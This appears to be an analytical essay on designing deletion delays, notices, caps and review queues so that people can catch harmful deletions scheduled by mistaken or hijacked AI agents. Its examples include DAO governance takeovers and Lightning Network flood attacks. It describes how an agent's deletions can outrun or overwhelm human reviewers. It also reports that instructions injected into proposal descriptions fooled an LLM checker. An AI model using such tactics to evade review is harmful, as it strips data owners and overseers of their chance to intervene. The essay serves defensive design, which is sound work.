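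AWS's *Enable time to live (TTL) in DynamoDB* describes an optional console preview that simulates a date and shows a few of the items that would expire. This small sample can confirm that the rule uses the right field, but not that it won't expire items that should be kept, so reviewers should also ask for a full count of the items that would expire.

The rule change itself should have a delay. If a change takes effect only after *D* days, every object has at least that long:

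*T* = max(*D*, *A* − *a*).

A 14-day delay would give people time to save the 335 backups in the earlier example. S3 applies a new rule in a few minutes and DynamoDB in an hour, which is far too little time.

AWS already offers this kind of delay for Recycle Bin, its store of deleted disks and snapshots. An owner can lock the rule that sets how long Recycle Bin keeps them. According to AWS's *Lock a Recycle Bin retention rule*, anyone who unlocks the rule must wait 7 to 30 days before changing it. AWS advises making this wait longer than the time the owner needs to discover and respond to a breach.

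Owners can build something similar for S3 lifecycle rules by keeping the rules in a configuration file and having a deployment system apply approved changes after a wait. An agent could then propose a change to the file without having permission to edit the bucket's rules directly.

Cancelling an expiration should also be quick. If a lifecycle rule applies only to objects with a particular tag, removing the tag protects an object because S3 checks the tag again just before removing the object. This is faster than editing the rule, since the change can take up to 15 minutes to propagate. However, permission to add the tag becomes, in effect, permission to delete.

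An alert on the rule change gives people the earliest notice. Elastic considers the rule change the critical event to detect, because the deletions that follow are automated and often silent. Its alert has a low severity rating, and administrators often add expiry rules for ordinary reasons such as saving money. Including the number and type of affected objects would help distinguish a rule for temporary files from one for a company's backups.

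Expiration rules with long terms need a second alert shortly before they first remove data, because the people who received the original alert may have left or forgotten it. For imported key material, AWS recommends an alarm that leaves plenty of time to reimport it.

People will still miss some alerts, so owners should keep recoverable versions. In a versioned S3 bucket, the owner can choose how many days S3 keeps an old version after the object expires. This period is a true deletion delay because it starts at expiry, however old the object is. A lifecycle rule controls the period, so shortening it should require the same approval and wait as any other reduction in retention.

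For data that should never expire, S3 owners can require a second authentication factor for permanent deletion, because S3 doesn't support lifecycle rules on buckets with that requirement. They can also put a retention lock on a version, which prevents lifecycle rules from permanently removing it. DynamoDB owners who need more than 35 days can have a program copy each expired item from the table's stream into an archive, which the agent shouldn't be able to delete from.

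## Can an agent wait out the delay without anyone noticing?

UniSuper's private cloud was scheduled for deletion a year in advance, and nobody cancelled the deletion because nobody knew about it. A deletion that an agent schedules can go through the same way, without the agent bypassing the delay, if nobody who could cancel it finds out in time.

### Discouraging the requester and alerting other people

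A deletion delay can prevent a loss in two ways. It can discourage the requester, who may calm down, lose interest or worry about getting caught. It can also give other people time to notice the request and cancel it.

A delay discourages a requester only if waiting is a burden. An employee who schedules a spiteful deletion with a 30-day window has to come to work for a month while any colleague might find it. An agent sends one request, and the provider's countdown continues after the agent's session ends. The agent may keep no memory of the request. A mistaken agent also has no reason to reconsider, because it has concluded that the deletion is correct.

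The people behind an attack may still mind waiting. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that criminal groups sought immediate impact and deliberately destroyed their victims' means of recovery, including backups in cloud storage. An extortionist who must wait 30 days for the backups to disappear has less leverage on the first day. Espionage groups often stay hidden for months, so the same wait would hardly hinder them.

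Some systems deliberately make waiting expensive. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members vote on proposals with tokens they hold on a blockchain. A proposal contains code that runs if the vote passes. In *SoK*, a review of 28 attacks and incidents at DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) point out that a longer wait before the code runs can force an attacker to keep holding tokens that may lose value.

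Even then, somebody has to check. In November 2023, an attacker at a DAO called Indexed Finance sold their tokens before voting on their proposal ended. Anyone could then have cancelled the proposal, but nobody did, and other members only narrowly voted it down.

A deletion system could copy this idea by tying each pending deletion to the credential that requested it. If a team revoked a hijacked agent's credential, every deletion the agent had scheduled would lapse, and nobody would have to find them one by one. Someone would still have to notice the hijacking.

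### How much does a longer window help?

Suppose a notice reaches a capable person with probability *q*. A capable person here is someone who can recognise a wrong deletion and has permission to cancel it. People don't respond after a fixed time, so suppose the response time is random, with a mean of *m* days. The simplest assumption is that someone who hasn't responded yet is equally likely to respond on each following day. The response time then has an exponential distribution, and the chance that it exceeds the window is e^(−*W*/*m*). The chance of cancellation is

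*P* = *q*(1 − e^(−*W*/*m*)).

With a mean response time of two days, the results are:

| Window | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 57% | 19% |
| 7 days | 87% | 29% |
| 30 days | 90% | 30% |

Railway's window is 2 days, and AWS allows 7 to 30 days for encryption keys. Going from 2 days to 7 helps a lot if notices usually arrive, but going from 7 to 30 adds less than three percentage points. If notices rarely arrive, even a 30-day window does worse than a 2-day window with reliable notices, because *P* can never exceed *q*.

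Long windows help slow teams more than fast ones. If the mean response time is 10 days and *q* is 0.9, the chance of a response before the window closes is about 45% with a 7-day window and about 86% with a 30-day window.

These values of *q* and *m* are illustrations, not measurements, and the formula depends on several assumptions:

- The notice goes out as soon as someone schedules the deletion. If it arrives *n* days later, *W* becomes *W* − *n*.
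- The length of the window doesn't affect *q*. In practice a longer window gives people more chances to come across the deletion by accident, so the formula somewhat understates the value of waiting.
- Anyone who responds to a wrong deletion cancels it, and it stays cancelled. This is optimistic, especially if the reviewer has many others to check or the agent schedules the deletion again.
- Response times are exponential. Real people tend to answer quickly or forget altogether, and forgetting has the same effect as a lower *q*.

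An attack on Synthetify, a cryptocurrency project, shows how low *q* can get. Its DAO had been inactive for most of a year when, in 2023, an attacker submitted more than 20 junk proposals over two months to see whether anyone was paying attention. Each was open for seven days, and only the attacker voted. The attacker then passed a proposal that released the project's funds. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the loss at $230,000. A 30-day voting period probably wouldn't have prevented the theft.

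### The Build Finance takeover

At Build Finance, a DAO that funded other cryptocurrency projects, an alert helped stop one takeover attempt in February 2022. The next attempt triggered no alert and succeeded. According to The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022), the project had published few updates for months, and members were complaining about the silence. Its treasury had held about $522,000 the previous August.

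On 9 February someone using the wallet suho.eth proposed giving it the power to create new BUILD tokens, which members used to vote. A bot normally posted new proposals in the project's Discord chat. A moderator warned members there and asked them to vote against this proposal, which failed. *Who Controls a DAO?*, an essay from that April, reports that only one person voted against it.

The attacker then moved the tokens to another wallet and submitted a second proposal. This time the bot posted nothing. Voting lasted 24 hours, according to the essay, and nobody mentioned the proposal in the chat. It passed with about 5,000 votes for and none against, which represented less than 5% of all the tokens. The Block dates the result to 10 February, and the blockchain security company Beosin (2022) dates it to 11 February.

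The attacker now controlled the token and the treasury. They created 1.1 million BUILD tokens and used them to drain the pools of money that let people trade BUILD on two exchanges. They also took and sold 130,000 tokens of another currency from the treasury, then created another billion BUILD. On 14 February the project announced a "total and irrecoverable loss" of the treasury.

Estimates of how much the attacker took differ. The Block's figure of about $470,000 appears to cover only the roughly 160 ether that the attacker sent to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency goes. Beosin's figure of about $1.12 million also includes some $500,000 in coins pegged to the dollar.

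There may have been one more chance to stop the attack, because Beosin found that control of the token passed through a timelock, software that normally holds an approved change for a set time. By Beosin's dates, the attacker created the billion tokens the day after the vote, so any extra delay was short, and nobody used it to intervene.

Accounts also differ on why the bot failed. The Block says it didn't pick up the proposal, and the essay says it broke. Vice's *Democratic DAO Suffers Coup, New Leader Steals Everything* quotes the project's belief that the attacker had disabled it. Members relied on one alert, and when it didn't come, they couldn't tell whether the bot had failed or there was no proposal to report.

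The missing alert may not have decided the outcome by itself. The essay says the attacker had about 2,000 tokens on the first attempt and 5,000 on the second. CryptoSlate's *Build Finance DAO hostile takeover, treasury drained* quotes the project as saying there weren't enough votes against the proposal. A warning could have brought out more opponents, but perhaps not enough to defeat it.

Like a pending deletion, the Build Finance takeover involved a short wait, a single automated notice and a group of people who weren't paying attention. But the attacker had to acquire tokens and win a vote, whereas a scheduled deletion usually completes by default. A deletion is also easier to stop, because one person with the right permission can cancel it, while Build Finance's members had to outvote the attacker. Notice is therefore probably more useful for deletions, since it only has to reach one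 person who can cancel.

Build Finance's proposals were also public, so any outsider could have warned people about them. But usually only people with access to an account can see its pending deletions. None of the reports suggests that an AI agent was involved.

### What the notice should describe

A notice can reach the right person and still fail because it describes the deletion wrongly. The easiest way to write a notice is to copy the requester's explanation, such as "removing unused test volumes". That explanation may be false if the agent has been hijacked, and it will repeat the mistake if the agent is mistaken. At Atlassian, the requester's explanation would have mentioned only an old add-on, while a notice generated from the script's list of identifiers would have described the deletion of 883 customer sites.

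DAO proposals show how well requesters describe their own requests, because each has a written description for voters and separate code that runs. Ma and colleagues compared the two in 25,051 proposals. About 90% lacked a complete and consistent description, and 16,497 didn't describe the code's actions at all. The Build Finance takeover was one of these, so members would have learned little even from a working bot that copied the description.

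Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found a much lower rate. Their software flagged 671 of 10,190 executed proposals, and reviewers confirmed that 544 of them, about 5% of the total, did something materially different from what the description said. The rates probably differ because the studies covered different platforms and because Ma and colleagues used a stricter test, failing any proposal that left out a function or a parameter. Neither rate can be applied to deletion requests. But Cai and colleagues judged 69 of the 544 mismatches malicious and the other 475 careless, which suggests that inaccurate descriptions are a problem even when nobody is attacking.

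Some of the malicious descriptions were detailed and looked routine. One at Pepe Cash, another DAO, named a marketing wallet and an exact sum (about 4 trillion tokens), but the code sent 12.6 trillion to a different address. A proposal at Fei DAO described a trade much like one that members had already approved, but its code would have handed over administrative control. By contrast, the whole description of a large transfer from Aggregated Finance was the letter "a".

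A preview doesn't help if the requester supplies it. The voting site Tally can show a proposal's expected result, but the proposer submits that result, so voters can't confirm that it matches the code. Cai and colleagues instead run each proposal on a copy of the blockchain and record what it does. A language model then looks for a passage in the description that supports each action. For risky actions, the passage must give an address, an amount or a named operation. In a test on 3,864 proposals, this method caught 98.3% of the mismatches, and 81.7% of its warnings were correct. In a smaller test, just asking a model whether a proposal did anything hidden caught fewer than half.

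The description can also mislead the model that checks it. When Cai and colleagues added instructions to the model in the description, up to 60% of their malicious proposals passed as consistent. Marking the description as untrusted data cut this to 4%. Ordinary code is a safer way to produce a deletion notice, and it is usually enough because the provider already knows which resources it will purge.

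The notice should name those resources and give their number, size and last use. It should also show what depends on them, which backups will be deleted with them, who made the request, when the purge is due and how to cancel it. AWS's console shows some of this to the person scheduling a key's deletion, but the people who could cancel the deletion need it more. The requester's explanation can go at the end, labelled as the requester's.

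What a scheduled deletion will remove can change during the window. People may add files to a folder that is due for deletion, or connect a new service to a database. Changes can also be deliberate. In the May 2023 takeover of Tornado Cash's DAO, the attacker replaced a proposal's code after members had approved it. A deletion system should save the list of resources when someone schedules the deletion and compare it with the current list shortly before the purge. If anything has been added, the system should send a new notice and restart the window.

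### How long do intrusions go undetected?

If every notice fails, the data survives only if someone discovers the problem another way. Security companies measure something similar called dwell time, the number of days between an attacker getting in and someone detecting it. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days for Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had got jobs under false pretences. Sophos (2026), another security company, reports a median of only three days, which it attributes to faster attackers as well as faster defenders, particularly where an outside team monitors the customer's systems.

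| Intrusions | Median dwell time | Common windows that are shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos, all cases | 3 days | 2 days |
| Mandiant, all cases | 14 days | 2 and 7 days |
| Mandiant, espionage and North Korean IT workers | 122 days | 2, 7, 14, 30 and 90 days |

The comparison is rough. Dwell time starts at the break-in, and an attacker may not schedule a deletion until much later, which would leave more of the window when someone detects the intrusion. But the team would still have to find the pending deletion and cancel it. Half of the cases also took longer than the median. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average of 393 days for intrusions that used the BRICKSTORM malware. By then, an organisation that keeps its logs for the standard 90 days has lost the record of how the attacker got in.

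Mandiant also reports that the victim's own staff noticed the intrusion first in 52% of cases, an outsider told the victim in 34%, and the attacker announced it in the remaining 14%. The attacker announced it in 44% of ransomware cases. If the announcement comes after the purge, the victim learns of the intrusion too late to reverse the deletion.

None of these figures covers an agent that makes a mistake with its own valid permissions, since there is no intrusion to detect. Google's experience that people discover most data problems within 60 days is probably a better guide to that case. Together, the figures favour a 30-day window over a 7-day one for important data when nobody can rely on being notified. They don't support extending the window indefinitely, since even 90 days is too short for half the espionage cases.

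### Making sure someone finds out

The first fix is to send notice through more than one channel. If two channels each reach someone who can act on it 70% of the time and fail independently, at least one succeeds 91% of the time. If both depend on the same mail server or administrator account, one fault can stop both, so the second adds little. An agent that can delete resources shouldn't be able to edit the alerts or the list of recipients.

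People also need to know when an alert stops working. Mandiant advises companies to send logs to a central place immediately and to set an alarm for when logging stops unexpectedly. A deletion alert system can likewise send a short message every day, even when no deletion is pending, to a separate monitor that raises an alarm if the message doesn't arrive. Build Finance's members could then have learned that their bot had failed.

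The alert should come from the list of pending deletions, so that it covers every way of scheduling one. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, an attacker at Kleros, another DAO, probably avoided the alerts in December 2023 by submitting a proposal in an unusual way, but people discovered the proposal and stopped it.

Systems often send deletion notices to whoever made the request. If an agent uses a developer's permissions, the notice goes to that developer, who may not know what the agent did, or to a mailbox the agent reads. The resource's owner should also get a copy, at an address stored where the deletion can't remove it.

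A reminder gives people a second chance to see the notice, but it has to arrive early enough for them to respond. Suppose a reminder has an independent 30% chance of reaching someone in the 30-day window with *q* = 0.3 and a mean response time of two days. A reminder seven days before the purge raises the chance of cancellation from 30% to about 50%, but one sent a day before raises it only to about 38%. A long window is therefore more valuable if the system uses it to send reminders. Sophos describes ransomware as "a firmly off-hours activity", so the first notice of an attack may well arrive at night or on a weekend. Reminders should therefore arrive during working hours.

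Sending a notice doesn't show that anyone has read it. The system can prompt a named person to acknowledge it and contact someone else if there is no answer within a day or two. The organisation can then also estimate *q* from the share of notices acknowledged. The acknowledgement has to come from someone other than the requester, through an account the agent can't use. An acknowledgement is weak evidence that anyone checked the deletion, because people click through routine messages, particularly when they get many.

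The provider can also disable the resource at the start of the window, as AWS does with encryption keys, so that people who depend on it complain. How well this works depends on how often they use the resource. If uses come at random, *u* days apart on average, the chance of at least one failed use during the window is

1 − e^(−*W*/*u*).

For a database that people use every day, the chance that someone notices within a week is more than 99%. For a resource used about once a month, it is 21% with a 7-day window and 63% with a 30-day window, so a longer window helps here. For a backup needed about once a year, it is only 8% even with 30 days. Owners can catch a disabled backup within seven days by restoring a test file from each backup every week.

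Disabling a resource alerts people to its deletion only if it also stops existing connections. The encrypted disk described earlier kept working while it stayed attached to its server, so nobody had a reason to complain. A person also has to learn of the failure. A program that uses the resource may just keep retrying, and an agent may create an empty replacement and carry on. The error message should therefore include the resource's pending-deletion status, the purge date and instructions for cancelling, and the monitoring system should send it to the owner.

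If the system disables a resource as soon as someone requests its deletion, a mistaken or hostile request causes an immediate outage. This is usually better than a permanent loss a month later, if staff can restore the resource within minutes. Where even a short outage would be dangerous, as in a hospital, a second person should approve the request before the system disables anything.

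## What happens when many deletions are scheduled at once?

A notice saves the data only if its recipient has time to check the deletion and cancel it. One check might take 20 minutes. A program working at the speed of the coding agent that destroyed 48,000 files could schedule 1,000 deletions in a little over two seconds. Reviewers would need weeks to check them all, and any deletions they don't reach in time will usually go ahead.

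Pending deletions behave like a queue in which every item has a deadline. The number that people check depends on the window, *W*, and on review capacity, *c*, which is how many pending deletions reviewers can properly check per day.

### A single burst

Suppose a program schedules *N* deletions at the same moment. Reviewers can check at most *cW* of them before the window closes, so the share they check is at most

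min(1, *cW*/*N*).

If one of the deletions is harmful and could be anywhere in the queue, this is also the chance that a reviewer examines it. With 1,000 deletions and a capacity of 20 a day, the results are:

| Window | Deletions checked | Chance of examining the harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 140 | 14% |
| 30 days | 600 | 60% |
| 50 days | 1,000 | 100% |

These figures are optimistic. A team that works only on weekdays can check 100 deletions in a 7-day window. A team that already receives 15 ordinary requests a day can check only five more a day, or 35 in a week. If the notice takes *n* days to arrive, the limit falls to *c*(*W* − *n*).

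A burst also delays the review of everyone else's deletions. If reviewers start with the oldest request, a request that arrives the next day waits behind the whole burst. *RADAMS* (2021) calls the deliberate version an informational denial-of-service attack, in which many feints overload human operators and hide the real attack. An agent can overload reviewers in the same way by mistake.

### A steady overload

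A longer delay helps with a single burst because reviewers eventually catch up, but it hardly helps if requests keep arriving faster than they can check them.

Suppose λ requests arrive each day, and λ is greater than *c*. After *T* days there have been λ*T* requests. Reviewers have until day *T* + *W* to check the last of them, so they can check at most *c*(*T* + *W*). The unchecked share is therefore at least

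1 − (*c*/λ)(1 + *W*/*T*).

As *T* grows, the term containing *W* shrinks towards zero, and the unchecked share approaches 1 − *c*/λ however long the window is. With 100 requests a day and capacity to check 20, this limit is 80%. Over a full year, extending the window from 7 days to 30 reduces the unchecked share only from about 79.6% to 78.4%.

The longer window can even make things worse by delaying the discovery of mistakes. If reviewers start with the oldest requests and can't keep up, the backlog grows until they reach each request just before its purge. With a 30-day window, they then find a mistake after about 30 days instead of 7. If the system disables resources during the window, the outage lasts that much longer.

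Barrer (1957) studied queues like this in *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Indifferent Clerks*, which models customers who are available for a fixed time and then leave, and calculates how many leave without service. The companion paper, *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service* (Barrer, 1957), distinguishes customers who stay once a clerk has started serving them from those who leave at the deadline regardless. Pending deletions are usually of the second kind, because a purge can go ahead while someone is still investigating. The reviewer's time is then wasted, and the unchecked share rises above 1 − *c*/λ. A system can avoid this by pausing the countdown for a day or two when a reviewer opens a request.

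*Call centers with impatient customers* (Zeltyn and Mandelbaum, 2005) reports real data on overload from half an hour at an American health insurer, when the incoming calls needed about 180 staff and only about 163 were working. The formula predicted that 9.4% of callers would give up, which matched the observed share.

Zeltyn and Mandelbaum's proof for overloaded queues assumes that patience varies between callers, whereas a deletion window is usually the same for every request. But in their numerical comparison, the share of callers who gave up was almost the same whether patience varied or was identical for everyone, except when the load was close to capacity.

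Bassamboo and Randhawa (2010) explain the formula in *On the Accuracy of Fluid Models for Capacity Sizing in Queueing Systems*. Arrivals beyond capacity have to leave unserved, and any time staff are idle adds to the loss. In one of their examples, 200 customers arrive in a period in which staff can serve about 167. The formula predicts a loss of 33.33 customers, and the exact calculation gives 33.37. According to *Fluid Models for Multiserver Queues with Abandonments*, performance under heavy load depends on the average service time and hardly at all on how much that time varies. A team can therefore estimate *c* from its average review time, even if some reviews take a minute and others an afternoon.

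When a team has spare capacity on average, the length of the window matters again. *Heavy traffic analysis for EDF queues with reneging* (2011) gives a formula for the share of customers lost when everyone has the same deadline. Suppose a team can check 20 requests a day, 19 arrive on an average day, and both arrival and review times are random. If the team is treated as a single reviewer, the formula predicts that about 0.7% of requests are lost with a 2-day window and less than 0.01% with a 7-day window. A window of a week or more can absorb ordinary busy days, but only if the team keeps up on average.

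### When thousands of payments came due together

The closest studied analogue to a burst of deletions comes from the Lightning Network, a payment system built on Bitcoin. Two users lock money in a "channel" and exchange payments between themselves, without recording most of them on Bitcoin's blockchain. If one user stops responding, the other has to claim each unresolved payment on the blockchain before a deadline, after which the unresponsive user can take the money. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and each block has limited space, so only a certain number of claims can get through in time.

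*Flood & Loot* (Harris and Zohar, 2020) simulated what happens when many Lightning channels reach the same deadline. Each channel held 483 unresolved payments, the default limit in LND, the most widely used Lightning software. With 100 channels, the victims had to claim 48,300 payments. They claimed about 40,900, roughly 85 channels' worth, and lost the other 7,402. This matches the paper's conclusion that 85 channels are enough to guarantee some theft, even if the victims' claims fill every block. Beyond that point, the payments in each additional channel are lost as well. In the notation used for deletions, the loss is *N* − *cW*. Other users normally take up part of each block, so fewer than 85 channels would be enough in practice.

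The victims made their position worse by acting late. LND allowed 40 blocks for claiming a payment but started only 10 blocks before the deadline. By the same arithmetic, using all 40 blocks would have raised the threshold to about 340 channels. Another program, Eclair, allowed 144 blocks and used only the last six. A deletion team that has a 30-day window but checks the queue only in the final week makes much the same mistake.

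Harris and Zohar propose several repairs, and most have an equivalent for deletions:

- Allow fewer unresolved payments per channel. Two other Lightning programs had a limit of 30 instead of 483, which by the same arithmetic would raise the threshold to roughly 1,400 channels. The drawback is that a low limit makes it easier for someone to fill a channel and block other people's payments.
- Start claiming earlier, and earlier still when a channel has many unresolved payments or a lot of money at stake.
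- Send all the claims at once instead of waiting for the blockchain to confirm that the channel has closed.
- Set higher limits for partners with a good record and lower ones for strangers.

They still conclude that nobody can prevent the attack completely, because it exploits the way these payments work.

*Mass Exit Attacks on the Lightning Network* (Sguanci and Sidiropoulos, 2022) reports that in a snapshot from May 2022, 30 of the network's 17,813 nodes were on one side of 23.7% of all channels. If those 30 stopped responding, everyone on the other side would have to close their channels through the blockchain. In simulations using real records of Bitcoin traffic, users who offered low fees during the congestion that began in December 2017 would have waited almost two months to get their money back. The wait was much shorter in the quieter conditions of January 2022. The paper presents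 this as a warning about centralisation, not as an immediate threat.

Sguanci and Sidiropoulos also modelled theft by the same kind of group. A longer response period made theft harder, but honest users had to wait longer for their money whenever a partner disappeared. A proposal mentioned in the paper would avoid this trade-off by extending the period only when the blockchain is congested. A deletion system can do this more easily than a blockchain, because the provider controls the clock.

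By 2022, Lightning software had implemented "anchor outputs", which Harris and Zohar had described in 2020 as a recent proposal. Anchor outputs let users raise the fee on a closing transaction to compete harder for space in a block, but a higher fee doesn't create more space. Users could already raise the fee on the penalty transactions that prevent theft. In the 2022 simulations of heavy congestion, they had to do so at least every five blocks to avoid a significant risk of theft.

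### How carefully people check

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every harmful deletion they examine. Studies of people who supervise AI agents suggest that reviewers miss many.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permission requests that coding agents send. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". The paper also cites a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests may have been fine.

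In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. These answers are self-reported, so they probably overstate how careful people are.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the agent's task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. One of the seven was the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which 35.3% approved.

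Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Another group first set standing rules, such as "ask me before deleting something", which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. This group approved 66.8% of the prompts about actions beyond the task, including 58.6% of those about the timesheet. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this group saw only the prompts they had chosen to receive. Even so, designers can't assume that people who see fewer requests will examine them more carefully.

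Approval requests also contribute to real losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

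Industrial plant operators face a similar problem, called an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than one person can respond to them. An organisation that reviews deletions should likewise measure how many requests each reviewer receives, not only how many the whole system handles.

If reviewers recognise a harmful deletion with probability *a*, the chance of stopping one in a burst falls to

*a* × min(1, *cW*/*N*).

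With *a* = 0.65, roughly the share who refused to delete the timesheet, a 30-day window gives 39% instead of 60%. This still assumes the notice arrives.

The same experiment's results suggest that reviewers could use their time better by looking quickly through all the deletions first and fully checking only the suspicious ones. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision, so at that pace one person could look through 1,000 deletions in a little over two hours. Participants refused about 60% of the actions they should have refused and about 6% of those the task required. A first pass with the same error rates would mark about 60 harmless deletions, which a team could check properly within three or four days. If one of the 1,000 were harmful, this method would have a 60% chance of catching it, compared with 14% for careful checks alone in a 7-day window.

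That estimate is probably too high. More than a third of the actions in the experiment were inappropriate, and people pay less attention when they expect almost everything to be fine. But even if the quick pass caught only 30%, it would do twice as well as careful checks alone. The quick pass depends on a notice that shows at a glance what each deletion would remove.

### Capping the number of pending deletions

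The most direct remedy is to limit how many deletions can be pending at once. If reviewers can check *c* deletions a day and the window is *W* days, a limit of *cW* ensures that no more deletions reach their purge date in any *W*-day period than reviewers can check in that time. The limit therefore works against both a burst and a steady overload. For a team that checks 20 a day, it would be 140 with a 7-day window and 600 with a 30-day window.

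The cap has to apply to all the pending deletions that the same reviewers handle. If ten agents share one review team and each has its own cap of 140, the team could face 1,400 pending deletions. Each agent's cap should be 14, or the ten should share a single cap of 140.

A cap also delays legitimate clean-up. At 140 deletions a week, a company would need eight weeks to remove 1,000 old test volumes, and it would keep paying for storage in the meantime. One busy agent could fill a shared cap and stop everyone else from deleting anything, including personal data that the company is legally required to erase. Harris and Zohar found the same weakness in low limits on Lightning channels. Reserving part of the cap for people would keep urgent deletions possible, and large clean-ups could be approved separately, as a batch.

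When a request exceeds the cap, the system should leave the resource untouched and report clearly that it scheduled nothing, so that an agent doesn't keep retrying.

### Longer windows for larger batches

Another option is to accept all the requests and extend the window. Reviewers need *N*/*c* days to check a burst, so a system could use

max(*W*, *N*/*c*)

plus a few days' margin. For 1,000 deletions and a capacity of 20 a day, this comes to 50 days. That is longer than the European Union's one-month limit for answering erasure requests, so those deletions need a separate route.

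Programs often send deletions one at a time, so the system should count all of a requester's pending deletions together. It can also set the length of each deletion's review window by its place in the queue. The 100th request can keep the ordinary 7-day window because it needs only five days of review time, while the 1,000th needs 50 days.

Longer windows don't solve a steady overload. With 100 requests a day and the capacity to review 20, the backlog grows by 80 a day. After a month it contains 2,400 requests, and a new request needs a 120-day window. The data is safe as long as the window keeps growing, but the storage bill grows too, and almost nothing gets deleted. At that point the organisation needs a cap, more reviewers or larger units of review.

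### One decision for a whole batch

If reviewers can approve or reject 1,000 deletions as one batch, *N* falls from 1,000 to 1. This works well when everything in the batch is of the same kind. Every identifier on the list behind Atlassian's outage was of the wrong kind, so a reviewer who looked up just one would probably have discovered the mistake.

Checking a sample is much less useful when only a few items are wrong. The chance that a random sample of 20 contains at least one wrong deletion is:

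| Wrong deletions in a batch of 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 20 includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The software should sort a batch before anyone approves it. It can group the resources by type, owner, size and last use, and separate anything unusual, such as a single production database among 999 test volumes. The reviewer then makes one decision about the test volumes and another about the database.

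*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment on approval screens of this kind, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four screens. Two of the screens showed the same facts, one in chronological order and the other organised around the cumulative consequences of the agent's actions. The comparison addresses whether people reviewing a batch decide better when the same information has been organised for them.

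Approving deletions in a batch also makes each mistake more damaging, since one careless click can delete everything in it. Large batches should need two reviewers. If each reviewer would wrongly approve a harmful batch 35% of the time and they decide independently, both will approve it only about 12% of the time. But the second reviewer may trust the first, so the system should hide each reviewer's decision from the other.

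### Choosing what to check first

When reviewers can't check every deletion, they can start with the ones that would do the most damage. A team that can review 140 of 1,000 scheduled deletions in a 7-day window will examine the harmful one if it ranks among the first 140. Recent use is a helpful signal for the ranking, and AWS already tracks it for encryption keys. But recent use is a poor guide to backups, which may go unused for years and then be the only copy left. The ranking should give more weight to whether another copy exists and what depends on the resource.

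Ignoring some notices can also help. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) presents a model in which risk is lowest when operators deliberately leave some alerts unattended, because each extra alert distracts them from the others. A deletion system could list low-value items, such as temporary files, in a daily summary and send separate notices only for the rest.

Ranking suits mistaken agents best, because they don't choose their targets to avoid review, whereas an attacker may. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) point out in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* that any fixed order lets a determined attacker choose actions that defenders rarely investigate. Their model gives the defender a limited budget for investigations and assumes that the attacker knows the defender's policy and every past decision. The best response is to choose what to investigate partly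 at random, so that the attacker can't predict the next check. In tests on intrusion and fraud detection, this protected better than the alternatives they tried.

*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) applies a similar model to database audits. In that model, would-be violators weigh what they could gain against the chance and consequences of detection, and some give up. This deterrent effect mostly disappears with a mistaken agent, which has not identified its action as a violation.

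A team with time for 140 checks could check the 100 highest-ranked deletions and a random 40 of the other 900. If only one of those 900 were harmful, the random checks would find it about 4% of the time. If 50 were harmful, they would find at least one about 90% of the time. Finding one is enough if the team can then stop the rest.

### Cancelling everything from one requester

A reviewer who finds one wrong deletion should be able to cancel everything from the same requester in a single action. Without that option, the team saves only the items it examines. With it, one discovery saves the whole batch. The table shows the chance of saving every wrongly scheduled resource in a burst of 1,000, again with a capacity of 20 a day and reviewers who recognise what they see:

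| Wrong deletions | Cancelling one at a time, 7 days | Cancelling one at a time, 30 days | Cancelling all, 7 days | Cancelling all, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 60% | 14% | 60% |
| 5 | Under 0.1% | 8% | 53% | 99% |
| 20 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Bulk cancellation helps most when an agent repeats a mistake, which agents often do, as Atlassian's script did 883 times. Reviewers still have to find a single wrong item themselves. Cancelling legitimate deletions along with the wrong ones does little harm. If 980 of the 1,000 deletions were legitimate, the company pays for some extra storage and schedules those 980 again later.

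The system has to record which agent, session and credential made each request. If an agent works under a developer's account, the reviewer should be able to cancel the agent's deletions without cancelling the developer's own. Bulk cancellation should also put the resources back into service. A cancelled AWS key deletion leaves the key disabled, so a team that cancels 1,000 deletions still has to enable 1,000 keys. Teams should practise bulk restores before they need one. Atlassian had no way to restore in bulk when its outage began.

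## What happens when a cancelled deletion is scheduled again?

Cancelling a deletion doesn't remove the reason the agent scheduled it. An agent instructed to clear out unused databases may schedule the same database for deletion again the next day. The cycle repeats until someone changes the agent's instructions or fails to cancel in time.

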